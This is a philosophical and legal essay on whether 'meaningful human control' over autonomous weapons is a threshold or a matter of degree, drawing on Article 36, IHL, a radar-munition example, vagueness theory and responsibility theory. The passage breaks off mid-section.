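# Meaningful Human Control over Weapons: A Threshold or a Matter of Degree?

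## The phrase and the question it raises

Meaningful human control is the control over the use of force that people must keep, morally or legally, when weapons can find and strike targets on their own. Campaigners coined the phrase in 2013, and the diplomats, lawyers and philosophers who took it up still disagree about what such control consists of. They disagree partly about the word "meaningful". On the threshold view, control is meaningful only once it reaches a certain level. On the degree view, control can be more or less meaningful, and there is no level at which its moral worth begins.

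An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and strikes targets without further human action. Simple versions have existed for years. *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memo to diplomats from the British disarmament group Article 36, gives the example of the sensor-fused artillery shell. A commander picks a target area shortly before launch, and the shell's sensors search it for a set pattern, such as the heat of an armoured vehicle's engine. The weapon then strikes the first object that matches. The commander doesn't choose that object, which could be a tractor or a school bus, since these have warm engines too.

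In September 2026 a group of government experts meeting under a United Nations weapons convention agreed on similar wording. They described a lethal autonomous weapon system as "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result and without intervention by a human operator. Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the word "capable" makes this description very broad.

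Anyone who uses such a weapon in war is bound by international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict. Three of its principles matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The principle of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take steps to spare civilians, including verifying the target, choosing suitable weapons and calling off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

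### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" began as part of a complaint about British policy. In a 2011 doctrine note, the UK Ministry of Defence discussed drones that search for a type of target and report to a human supervisor. It said that letting such a drone fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step". The ministry thought this would be legal, provided the controlling system properly assessed the principles of international humanitarian law. In March 2013, a defence minister, Lord Astor, nonetheless promised the House of Lords that weapons would always operate under human control.

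The group's objection, in Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), was that a promise of "human control" excludes almost nothing. Somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, if only the region it flies to and the kind of object it looks for. If that is enough, even a fully autonomous weapon is under human control. So Article 36 put an adjective in front and asked the government to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks. It gave three requirements, without claiming that the list was complete:

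- Information: the operator and the planners need to know enough about the target area, the reason why an object has come up as a target, the aims of the mission and the effects the weapon will have there.
- Action: a human operator has to start the attack by a positive act.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack have to answer for the outcome.

Richard Moyes, who runs Article 36, coined the phrase "meaningful human control". Heather Roff, a researcher who began working on it with him in 2014, recalls in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion* that he privately called it a "political concept", meant to get states to a negotiating table. That partly explains why it is so vague. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warned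 that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks" as the phrase spread, so one speaker might mean control over a weapon system and another control over each attack.

Roff also insists that the phrase never meant physical control, which nobody has over an arrow or a missile after release. Roff and Moyes meant control through processes and rules that people set up and run. This seems right, and it means that a weapon does not fall outside human control merely because it has been released.

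### Two premises and an open threshold

Moyes restated the case for diplomats in an April 2016 background paper, *Key elements of meaningful human control*. In it, Article 36 bases the requirement on two premises. The first is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a human who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer gives an indication, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise human control in a substantive sense.

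Hardly any government would defend a weapon with no human control, so a ban on such weapons settles little by itself. The argument rests mostly on the example of a person at a fire button. That person has full power over whether the weapon fires, but Article 36 holds that this is still too little control. It concludes that human control is necessary and must be substantial, and writes that "we use the term 'meaningful' to express that threshold".

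Article 36 deliberately left open where the threshold lies. The word "meaningful" mainly signals that states still have to define the control they require, and the group concedes that they would also have to do this with "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient". In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for the same 2016 meeting, Roff and Moyes list among the open issues whether a fundamental threshold exists at all. They expect the decision about where to draw the line to be political rather than purely technical. Writing later for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the legal scholar Lena Trabucco still found too little consensus on the threshold.

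The two premises do not establish the threshold view, because they only rule out two cases in which there is no human control or almost none. Someone who holds the degree view can reject both cases for that reason, without believing that there is a threshold somewhere above them.

Much of the 2016 paper fits the degree view. Article 36 argues that, in environments of equal complexity, a larger area and a longer time of independent operation make outcomes less predictable and so reduce control. The elements add up to an "extent" of control. But each element must also be sufficient, and so must the total.

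Both ways of talking appear, rather awkwardly, in an example about armoured vehicles. A commander sends a weapon against a group of them in a bounded area that the commander knows. The vehicles are then spread over wider and wider areas, which the commander knows less and less about. Article 36 asks at what point the commander's understanding becomes too limited for a reasonable legal judgement. It does not answer the question, and holds that the law alone does not settle it either.

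The legal worry behind this is that the word "attack" could be stretched. IHL calls for human judgement about each attack, and a single attack may hit several objects. If a commander can describe a weapon's long search for targets across a province as one attack, then one judgement at the start covers everything the weapon does afterwards. Article 36 wanted the word "meaningful" to prevent this.

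### Three components of control

Cases are easier to compare if we split control into three parts. The causal part is what the human can bring about or prevent in the attack. The epistemic part is what the human knows or can foresee about the target, the surroundings and the weapon. The normative part is whether the human weighs the morally relevant reasons, has authority to decide and refuse, and is accountable for the result.

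These correspond loosely to the action, information and accountability of the 2013 paper. Starting an attack is just half of the causal component, and by 2016 Article 36 had added a capacity for timely intervention, such as stopping a weapon that operates over a long period. Accountability is only part of the normative component, and the rest appears in the 2013 paper in a footnote on proportionality. Article 36 argued there that nobody can explain at what point civilian harm outweighs military advantage, so applying the rule requires a moral judgement, and that choosing to comply has value only if the person is free to choose otherwise.

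Trabucco doubts that accountability belongs in a definition of control, because it comes into play after the attack and, in Trabucco's view, control is meaningful only if it affects how the system behaves. Roff and Moyes had already partly answered this by arguing that people who expect to face consequences act differently beforehand. The objection has some force against accountability alone, but much less against the weighing of reasons and the authority to refuse, because a person can weigh reasons and refuse before the strike, and so prevent it.

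In the fire-button case, the causal component is as high as it could be, because nothing happens unless the person presses the button. The epistemic component is almost nil, which makes the normative component low too, since somebody who knows nothing about a target has hardly any reasons to weigh.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Writers on autonomous weapons often treat three questions as one: whether control varies in degree, whether it has moral worth only above a certain amount, and whether a law should set a threshold. They then mistake an answer to one for an answer to the others.

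It is hard to deny that control varies in amount. An operator can know more or less about a target area and have more or less time to stop a weapon. Both sides can accept this, because variation alone does not refute the threshold view. Water temperature varies continuously, for example, but water still boils at a particular point.

The dispute between the threshold view and the degree view is about moral worth. Suppose an operator who understands almost nothing comes to understand slightly more. This is a small moral gain on the degree view, but on the threshold view it may be worth nothing until the operator understands enough.

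Whether a law should draw a line is a question about institutions, and either answer is compatible with any view of moral worth. The danger of driving rises more or less smoothly with speed, yet legislators set the limit at a round number because drivers and police need one. Conversely, a person may be certain that a moral threshold exists and still doubt that a treaty could locate it.

States argue mostly about the law. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026 (recorded in an automatic transcript under the United Nations title *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*), Austria called for a protocol to "draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable". Russia agreed that human control is important but wanted each state to decide on its forms and methods. Either government could hold its position without taking a view on where the moral worth of control begins.

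### The radar case

Three variants of one example will test the two views. In each, a force releases a munition that searches for radars and strikes them. An "emitter" is anything that gives off the kind of signal the munition looks for.

| Variant | What the operator knows | Where and how long the munition searches | What the operator can do after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Has identified one particular radar | 5 square kilometres, ten minutes | Recall the munition over a working link |
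| B | Has general intelligence on likely emitters | 500 square kilometres, six hours | Try to recall it over an unreliable link |
| C | Sees only a label for each emitter found | An area the operator has not studied | Approve each strike, with five seconds to do so |

Radars are a fairly clean example. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) counts military radars, along with tanks and warships, among the objects that are military objectives by nature. Such an object is much less likely to turn out to be civilian at the moment of the strike than, say, a bus that carried soldiers in the morning and has gone back to carrying commuters. Legal questions remain, because airports and weather services run radars too, and a military radar may stand beside a block of flats.

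In A, the operator is in a good position in every respect. The area is small enough to examine beforehand, little is likely to change in ten minutes, and if a convoy of refugees appears on the road next to the radar, the operator can call the munition back. The operator may not actually weigh the risk to civilians, but nothing in the set-up prevents them from doing so.

B covers a hundred times the area and lasts thirty-six times as long. Over six hours, people move in and out of the area, and the commander's aims may change. The operator knows what sort of emitter is likely to be there, but not which one the munition will strike or what will be next to it. Because the link may fail, the decision to release the munition could be the last one a human makes about the strike.

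In C there is no strike unless the operator decides on one, which gives the operator more control over each strike than in either of the other variants. Trabucco describes a similar scene in which the drone fires by default. It requests permission to hit a vehicle, and when the window closes while the operator is still deliberating, it fires anyway and kills six noncombatants. Even in C, though, the operator has only a label and five seconds to go on, and is in a similar position to the person at the fire button.

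The three variants also differ in whether they fit the experts' 2026 description of a lethal autonomous weapon system. Before its adoption, the group's chair distinguished targets that the attacking personnel have themselves determined from a class of targets from which the system chooses, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. A system that chooses within a class still counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system. B therefore fits the description if its strikes can kill. A is debatable, because the operator picked the radar but the same munition may well be able to hunt a whole class of targets. C seems to fall outside the description if the munition cannot fire without approval, since a human then intervenes before every strike. A weapon can therefore avoid being classed as autonomous even though its operator understands almost nothing about what it is about to hit.

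A ranks above B on the causal and epistemic components and no lower on the normative one, so defenders of either view can agree that A involves more control. B and C are much harder to rank because the operator in C can prevent any strike but knows almost nothing about each one, while the operator in B knows somewhat more but may be unable to prevent anything after release.

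## What separates a threshold from a matter of degree

To set aside the difficulty of ranking variants B and C of the radar case, we can pretend that a single number, c, measures how much control a person has over an attack, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as anyone could have). M is the moral worth of that control, meaning how far it achieves what human control is supposed to achieve. The threshold view and the degree view are then different claims about how M depends on c.

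### Four shapes

Let t be the amount of control, if any, at which moral worth begins. The table sets t at 0.5 and shows four ways M could depend on c.

| Shape | Formula | c = 0.2 | c = 0.49 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.7 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | M = 0 if c < t; M = 1 if c ≥ t | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Straight scale | M = c | 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Floor with a jump | M = 0 if c < t; M = c if c ≥ t | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
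| Floor without a jump | M = max(0, c − t) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The switch is the pure threshold view. Control either qualifies or it doesn't, and an operator at 0.7 is no better in any morally important way than one at 0.5. The straight scale is the degree view. With a floor, control below t is worth nothing, as on the switch, but above t more control is worth more. Both floors belong to the threshold view because that view only concerns where moral worth begins. The objection that more control is better than less therefore counts against the switch but not against a floor.

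The two floors differ in whether the value of control jumps at t. If it does, control that barely qualifies is already worth 0.5. Otherwise, the value starts at zero, so control slightly above t is worth hardly more than control slightly below it.

This matters when somebody puts the line in the wrong place. The legal scholar Adam Kolber calls the relation between a legal input and its output smooth if a gradual change in the input leads to a gradual change in the output, and bumpy if a gradual change in the input sometimes has a dramatic effect and sometimes none. In *Line Drawing in the Dark*, Kolber (2021) points out that a slightly misplaced line does little harm where the relation is smooth but can do a great deal where it is bumpy. Suppose a commission believes that t is 0.45 when it is really 0.5, and approves a weapon at 0.46. The control is worth 0 on both the switch and the floor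 without a jump, but the commission thinks it is worth 1 on the switch and only 0.01 on the floor, so its error is much smaller on the floor.

The scale does not have to be straight. If we measured an operator's review time by its logarithm instead of in seconds, the line would become a curve, but M would still rise everywhere. Flat stretches and jumps also remain after a change of units like this one, so the difference between the threshold view and the degree view does not depend on how we measure control.

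But some curves that rise everywhere are very close to a switch. For example, M = c¹⁰ / (c¹⁰ + (1 − c)¹⁰) is about 0.02 when c is 0.4 and about 0.98 when c is 0.6. Someone who accepts this curve holds the degree view, because every gain in control adds something, but will agree with someone who accepts a switch about nearly every actual weapon. We therefore can't use the fire-button case to decide between the two views. We could only do that with cases of small gains at a low level of control, and most people's intuitions about those are weak.

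It is fair to question the use of formulas here. Wonnell (2011), in *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency*, asks whether mathematical threshold functions are the right way to think about the limits of moral prohibitions, given that our moral judgements are discontinuous. Discontinuity alone doesn't rule out formulas, because a function can have a jump in it, as the switch does. False precision is a greater danger, since nobody can measure control to two decimal places. The formulas are useful only for keeping track of which gains in control count.

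### Points inside a circle

It may seem odd that even large differences above t don't matter. The political philosopher John Rawls faced the same puzzle about equality. *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999) bases equal rights on two capacities, one for a conception of one's own good and one for a sense of justice. People have these capacities to different extents, so why should their rights be equal?

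Rawls answers with what he calls a range property. Being inside a circle is an example. Some points lie nearer the centre than others, but all are equally inside it. In the same way, everyone who meets a certain minimum of the two capacities has a claim to the same basic liberties. A person with an unusually fine sense of justice might make a better judge, and may deserve the benefits of that office, but has no claim to extra liberty.

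Meaningful control could be a range property of this kind, so the switch is at least coherent. Rawls gives less support to the threshold view's claim that control below t is worth nothing. He argues that the minimum is sufficient for equal justice but leaves open whether it is necessary, and he adds that it would be unwise in practice to withhold justice from people who fall short. The circle gives us no reason to believe the claim either.

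Rawls also thinks that whether we should look for a range property depends on our moral theory. If the aim is to maximise something, such as total satisfaction, every difference in capacity that affects the total is relevant. Rawls's own theory does not maximise anything like this, so it can ignore differences above the minimum. Something similar seems to hold for weapons. If people want human control in order to reduce wrongful deaths, any extra control that prevents more of them is worth having. But if they want it so that a person has really made the decision to kill, there might be a level of control that is sufficient, beyond which more adds nothing to that purpose.

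The philosopher Ian Carter uses range properties to explain equal respect. In *Basic Equality Revisited*, Carter (2021) argues that the range property rests on capacities that vary, but that we can have moral reasons to attend only to the range property without denying the variation. His reason is opacity respect, the idea that respecting people as agents partly means not looking inside them to find out exactly how rational they are. An official who graded citizens' reasoning before deciding how many votes each should get would fail to respect them, even if the grades were accurate.

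This reason does not seem to apply to weapons. Finding out how long an operator had to look at the screen does not insult the operator, and people living in the target area would presumably want that information.

The switch therefore needs some other justification. Floris (2023), in *Contingency, arbitrariness, and the basis of moral equality*, raises the general objection by asking why a capacity that matters up to the threshold stops mattering above it. Rawls treats extra capacity as good luck in the natural lottery, which should not affect anyone's basic rights. Floris replies that reaching the threshold is also a matter of luck, so luck can't explain why only the differences above it are irrelevant. Floris instead appeals to a moral attitude that we owe to every holder of moral status. Even if this works for persons, defenders of the switch have to find a counterpart for control. Defenders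 of a floor have less to explain, because they accept that differences above t count. They still face the difficult task of explaining why control below t counts for nothing.

### "Full", "tall" and "meaningful"

The word "meaningful" may offer some guidance. Linguists call an adjective gradable if it allows comparisons, as in "taller" or "more expensive". *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates* (Kennedy and McNally, 2005) finds large differences in how these adjectives are matters of degree.

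"Tall" and "expensive" have no highest degree, and the standard for applying them depends on the context. The Mars Pathfinder mission was cheap for a space mission but very expensive compared with other things called Pathfinder, such as mountain bikes. "Full" has a highest degree, and strictly speaking a glass is full only when it reaches that degree, although one glass can still be fuller than another. "Bent" requires only a minimum degree, so a rod with the slightest bend is bent.

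These differences affect what we can infer from a comparison. If one rod is straighter than another, the second isn't straight, and if one rod is more bent than another, the first is bent. But if Kim is taller than Lee, we can't infer whether either of them is tall, as Kennedy points out in *The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics*. The adjectives also take different modifiers. "Completely full" is fine, but "completely tall" sounds wrong because the scale of height has no top.

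People use "full" less strictly in ordinary speech. Drivers call a petrol tank full and then top it off, which Kennedy and McNally attribute to loose talk. Schumacher (2019), in *Vagueness and context-sensitivity of absolute gradable adjectives*, gives a pair of examples that differ in degree of fullness, even though "full" is supposed to be the model example of a word with a fixed standard.

"Meaningful" gives a mixed result on these tests. "Completely meaningless control" is good English, but "completely meaningful control" is odd. Kennedy and McNally report the same pattern for "unknown" and "famous", and conclude that the scale those two words share has a minimum but no maximum. So "meaningful", unlike "full", has no maximum. This fits the fact that hardly anyone who asks for meaningful control is asking for perfect control.

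The inference test suggests that "meaningful" behaves like "tall" rather than "bent", even though the scale of control has a bottom. We can say without obvious contradiction that new software has made an operator's control more meaningful than it was, but that it still isn't meaningful control. It would be a contradiction to say that a rod is more bent than before but still not bent, because any bend above zero is enough. Article 36's complaint about the fire button depends on the possibility that an operator has some control but not meaningful control.

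All this is rather thin evidence. Wellwood (2020), in *Interpreting Degree Semantics*, accepts the inference from "completely full" to a scale with an end point, but cautions against relying on this kind of reasoning generally. Writers on weapons also use "meaningful" in different ways. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes to military AI, says human oversight may be "more formal than meaningful", which seems to contrast real oversight with a sham. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) refers to achieving "sufficiently meaningful" control, as if control could be more or less meaningful.

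If "meaningful" does resemble "tall", the standard for calling control "meaningful" need not be the point where its moral worth begins, so having such a standard does not establish the threshold view. Height makes a difference even among people who are not tall, since the taller of two short people can reach a higher shelf. Control that falls short of "meaningful" could likewise have some moral worth, which increases as control does.

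In Kolber's example, a hundred women line up by height, and you have to say where the tall ones begin. You can't do this sensibly until you know whether they are needed to reach the top shelf of a closet or to play professional basketball. Once you know the height of the shelf, the answer can be quite exact. States that want to write "meaningful" into a treaty should therefore say what the control is for.

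### One second less

Words like "tall" give rise to the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding a single grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so it seems that a million grains aren't a heap either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), such an argument needs a series of cases ordered along a dimension that decides whether the word applies, with only a tiny difference between neighbours. The word must also be true of the first case and false of the last.

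The time that an operator has to review a strike can meet all these conditions. Suppose the operator needs to check twelve images of a target and its surroundings, at about twenty seconds each, and can cancel the strike at any moment. Ten minutes are enough to look at everything twice and think about it. In one minute the operator gets through three images. Let us stipulate that the first is clearly meaningful control and the second clearly isn't, and keep everything except the time the same. The argument then goes:

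1. With 600 seconds, the operator has meaningful control.
2. If 600 seconds are enough for meaningful control, so are 599.
3. If 599 seconds are enough, so are 598.
4. The same holds for every further second down to 60.
5. Therefore, with 60 seconds the operator has meaningful control.

Each of the 540 steps looks plausible, but the conclusion is false. The argument also works in reverse. If 60 seconds are too few, and one more second never makes the difference, then 600 seconds are too few. This argument is not a good objection to the threshold view, because the same reasoning would also show that nobody is tall.

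Sometimes a single second does matter. If an order to cancel takes 75 seconds to reach the weapon, an operator with 74 seconds can't prevent anything, so the step from 75 to 74 fails for an obvious reason. But this doesn't solve the puzzle, because control stops being meaningful well before the time available falls to 75 seconds. An operator with 76 seconds would have only one second to look at the images.

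How much trouble the paradox causes depends on the shape of M. If M is a switch, losing one particular second takes the worth of the operator's control from 1 to 0, which is hard to believe. If M is a straight scale, each lost second reduces that worth by the same small amount, and the mistake is to forget that small losses add up. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington compares this to a dieter who doesn't care about the difference that one chocolate makes. If M is a floor without a jump, extra time below some point is worth nothing, but the seconds just above that point are worth almost nothing too. Someone who accepts this shape can believe in a threshold and still agree that no single second matters much.

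Philosophers who study vagueness disagree about why no one can find the line. Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson, hold that it exists but that we can't know where it is. Perhaps 231 seconds are enough for meaningful control and 230 are not. Williamson argues that usage fixes a word's boundary in a way too complicated for anyone to work out. We can know that an operator has meaningful control only if slightly less time would also have been enough, so we can't know it in cases just above the line. Epistemicism keeps ordinary logic intact, but even its defenders admit that it is counterintuitive, and it seems especially hard to accept for a phrase as new and disputed as "meaningful human control."

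Supervaluationists think that a vague word can be made precise in many acceptable ways and that speakers have never chosen between them. One way might draw the line for meaningful control at 180 seconds and another at 300. A statement is true if it is true on all of these ways and false if it is false on all of them. So it is true that 600 seconds are enough, false that 60 are, and neither true nor false that 240 are. Every acceptable way draws a line somewhere, so it is also true that control stops being meaningful at some second, even though this isn't true of any particular second. Critics find it strange that such a claim could be true without a true instance. They also question whether the boundary between clear and unclear cases is sharp, since it looks just as blurred as the original one.

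Contextualists hold that the standard shifts as the conversation goes on. When we compare 231 seconds with 230, they are so obviously similar that we treat them alike, so the line never falls between the two cases we are considering. On Diana Raffman's account of how speakers go through a series step by step, an officer who has said "enough" all the way down and finally says "too little" at 200 seconds will now say the same about 201 and 205, which the officer had just called enough. Critics reply that this explains how people behave when led through a series, but the paradox concerns the series itself.

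All three camps can agree that ten minutes are enough in this example and one minute is not. A vague threshold still separates these clear cases, so vagueness neither refutes the threshold view nor supports the degree view. Rawls admitted that his minimum for equal rights was vague, but he warned against confusing this with the claim that basic rights should vary with capacity. Someone who believes in a vague threshold could even accept that truth comes in degrees, as some logicians do. "The operator has meaningful control" could then be 0.6 true at 240 seconds. That number would measure how true the sentence is, not how much the operator's control is worth, though the two are easy to confuse.

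### Two bad inferences

Meaningful control need not come in degrees just because control does. In Rawls's theory, citizens have an equal claim to liberty even though their capacity for justice varies. Similarly, age varies continuously, but a woman of fifty is no more entitled to vote than a woman of twenty. A defender of the degree view needs the further premise that each gain in control secures a bit more of what control is for. This is very plausible if the purpose is to avoid mistakes, but much less obvious if the purpose is to ensure that a human being made the decision.

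The law's need for a line doesn't show that the concept has one, as Kolber's main example from criminal law illustrates. In many American jurisdictions, a reckless killing can be either manslaughter or murder, depending on how reckless the killer was. A driver just over the alcohol limit who fails to stop completely at a junction and kills a pedestrian may face a charge of manslaughter. A driver at three times the limit who speeds down the wrong side of the road and kills someone may face a charge of murder. The jury has to choose between the two, and a murder conviction can mean many more years in prison. Yet recklessness has no natural break between the two drivers, and an Alabama court called the difference "one of degree, not kind".

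The same thing can happen with weapons. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) scores human control and then adds a cut-off, which it calls a "normative design threshold" rather than an existing legal standard. Such a cut-off may be sensible, but choosing it is not evidence that moral worth begins there.

Kolber objects that jurors usually have to draw the line between manslaughter and murder without knowing what sentence each verdict carries, so they have no sensible way to decide where it should go. He does not object to legal lines as such. Negotiators who expect to find their line in the definition of "meaningful" risk drawing it without knowing its consequences too. They would do better to ask what a state may do with a weapon on one side of the line but not with a weapon on the other.

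## Definitions that set conditions for control

Several writers have tried to define meaningful human control by listing conditions for it. Many of these conditions contain a word like "sufficient" or "proper", which leaves open how much is enough. They therefore involve matters of degree, even though the list looks like a threshold because a weapon either meets all the conditions or doesn't. Similarly, an employer who asks for good French has to decide what level to accept.

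### Enough information to judge the law

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, started from the way soldiers already use weapons. They compared campaigners' statements with examples from ground, air and naval combat, and arrived at three components:

- People make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
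- The weapon's design and testing, and the operators' training, give people effective control over its use.

Horowitz and Scharre contrast a version of the fire-button case, in which the person presses the button whenever a light bulb comes on, with a fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft too far away to see. The pilot may have only seconds, and everything the pilot knows about the target comes from sensors and computers. They still consider the pilot to have meaningful control, because the pilot uses that information and other knowledge of the weapon and the situation to judge whether the shot is lawful and appropriate.

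Horowitz and Scharre reject a stricter standard that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control proposed in 2014. That standard would require "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and a means of quickly stopping the attack. They reply that soldiers have lacked such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a stone from a sling. They prefer Article 36's word "adequate", and take it to mean enough information for an informed decision about whether the attack is lawful.

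So under this definition, control is either present or absent, but one of the conditions is having enough information, which is a matter of degree. How much is enough depends on the task, much as the height a person needs depends on how high Kolber's shelf is. An attack on a lone warship at sea may require much less information than an attack on a house in a town.

This improves on "sufficient" alone, but it doesn't make the cut-off exact. A commander can be 60 per cent or 95 per cent sure that a building is empty, and Horowitz and Scharre don't say which is enough. They also alternate between information that lets people "ensure" that an attack is lawful and information that lets them "assess" whether it is, which is a much weaker condition.

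Horowitz and Scharre hold that a definition is impractical if it rules out weapons that armies use today without controversy. But a definition fitted to present practice can't be used to judge whether that practice is good enough. At least 30 countries have defensive systems that fire at incoming missiles, rockets or planes under human supervision, without anyone pressing a button for each target, and Horowitz and Scharre count these as controlled. Yet they also cite the American Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 and killed the pilots, as a real case of the kind that raises worries about accountability.

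### A sufficient amount of everything

Roff and Moyes begin with technology in general. In their view, several things enhance human control:

- predictable, reliable and transparent technology
- accurate information about the aim, the technology and the context
- timely human action, with a chance to intervene
- accountability "to a certain standard"

All of these elements come in degrees. But for the use of force, Roff and Moyes, like Article 36, require a sufficient amount of each, so control must meet a separate minimum for every element.

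They concede that it may be difficult to say in detail how much control is sufficient. For example, "timely" intervention could mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and the harm it might do. For systems that work faster than people can, they allow another system to intervene. This seems to count as human control only because people decided beforehand when that system should step in.

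One of their requirements is that a weapon may not go on from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to and makes a legal judgement about the new attack. The order has to come from the tactical level, where people decide on particular attacks, so a general's plan for the whole campaign isn't enough. This requirement isn't a matter of degree, because a commander either gives such an order or doesn't. However, it depends on what counts as one "attack", a word Article 36 feared could be stretched. One order covers the six-hour search in variant B of the radar case if the whole search is a single attack, but if every radar is a separate attack, the munition breaks the rule as soon as it goes on to a second one.

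### Guidance control

The most detailed definition comes from the philosophy of moral responsibility. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza ask what kind of control people must have over their actions to be responsible for them. As compatibilists, they think people can be responsible even if everything they do has prior causes. They call the control that responsibility requires "guidance control", which has two conditions.

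The first condition is that the process leading to the action responds to reasons, though it is hard to say how responsive it has to be. Suppose a clerk steals from the till. On a strong standard, the clerk is responsible only if the same decision process would have led to honesty whenever there was sufficient reason for it. This is too strict, because it excuses everyone who knows better and steals anyway. A weak standard requires only one possible situation in which the clerk would have responded to a reason not to steal. That is too lenient, since a clerk who would refrain only when the customer wore a yellow hat would meet it, but hardly understands what is wrong with theft.

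Fischer and Ravizza therefore settle on moderate responsiveness, which is much stricter about recognising reasons than about acting on them. The clerk must recognise reasons in a regular way, including some moral reasons, but there only has to be one possible situation in which the clerk would act on them. Critics object that the requirement for acting is too loose. An agoraphobe who would leave the house only if it were on fire meets this requirement, but we might not blame that person for failing to help a stranger in the street.

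Responsibility is a yes-or-no matter here, but it depends on a scale that runs from one possible situation to all of them. "Moderate" refers to a range somewhere between those two ends.

The second condition is that the process must be the agent's own. Agents must believe, based on evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for this. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has chosen to rely on chance, so they can't blame chance for the result. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons very well, but through a process that is not their own.

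### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, apply this theory to machines. Their main step is to treat the weapon, its operators and its software together as the process through which people act. They choose a compatibilist theory because it doesn't base responsibility on a special human power outside ordinary causes. Handing part of a decision to a machine therefore doesn't automatically end anyone's responsibility.

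Fischer and Ravizza's first condition becomes tracking, which requires the whole system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The term comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that we know something only if our belief follows the facts. Suppose you watch a player win the Wimbledon final on television, without realising that rain has stopped play and the broadcaster is showing last year's match. The same player then wins this year's final too. Your belief that the player won this year is true, but you didn't know it, because you would have believed it even if the player had lost.

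For a weapon, this means that the system would register children at the target if and only if they were there. It must also do what the relevant people's reasons require, for instance by holding fire because of the children.

A good record does not prove tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies without a mistake by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Tracking also depends on what people know. A fuel gauge that always reads 10 per cent too high tracks the fuel for a crew that knows about the error, but not for a new crew that doesn't.

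The second condition, tracing, adapts the idea that the process must be the agent's own. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. This understanding can come before the event. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink before driving.

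Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires one person to have both kinds of understanding. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. The condition fails because no one person has both kinds of understanding, even though both exist within the organisation. Horowitz and Scharre let a pilot rely on others who have chosen the target, as long as each person is accountable for their own part. This is closer to how armies operate, but it could count the programmers and commanders as having meaningful control if each group did its own job reasonably well.

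### Where the cut-offs are hidden

Tracking and tracing are both more complicated than yes-or-no conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system may need to meet a "reasonable threshold" for how reliably it responds to the world, and that it should track the relevant reasons on a sufficient number of occasions. They also think the required level depends on the setting. A robot in a hospital should be more responsive to signs of distress than one in a shop.

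Even with an agreed number, testers would have to decide which possible situations count, and how heavily, before a score like 99 per cent meant anything. Suppose a weapon responds correctly in 990 of 1,000 simulated situations, but the ten failures are the only situations with an ambulance in them. It scores 99 per cent even though it doesn't respond to ambulances at all.

The tracing condition raises the question of how much the person has to understand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including its range and explosive power, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, whether anyone could switch it off immediately, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. A general may understand some of these well and the rest only vaguely.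 The phrase "in the position to understand" is even looser, since it might cover a general who was given the manual but didn't read it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven probably don't intend this, because they ask for commanders with a sound understanding and enough training to feel responsible.

Their definition sets a minimum, because a system that fails either condition is not under meaningful human control, however efficient it is. But they also write of achieving and enhancing such control, which implies that control above the minimum matters too. They give no separate argument that control below the minimum is worth nothing. They aim to explain when people remain responsible for what a system does, and whether responsibility itself has a threshold is a separate question.

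### Tracking and tracing in the radar case

In variant A, suppose that refugees stop next to the radar after the operator has released the munition. The munition detects only radar signals, so on its own it would still strike. But the operator is also part of the system, so if the operator sees the refugees and recalls the munition, the system as a whole has responded to a reason not to strike. If the operator notices such things nine times out of ten and the recall practically always arrives, the system responds correctly in about 90 per cent of these situations.

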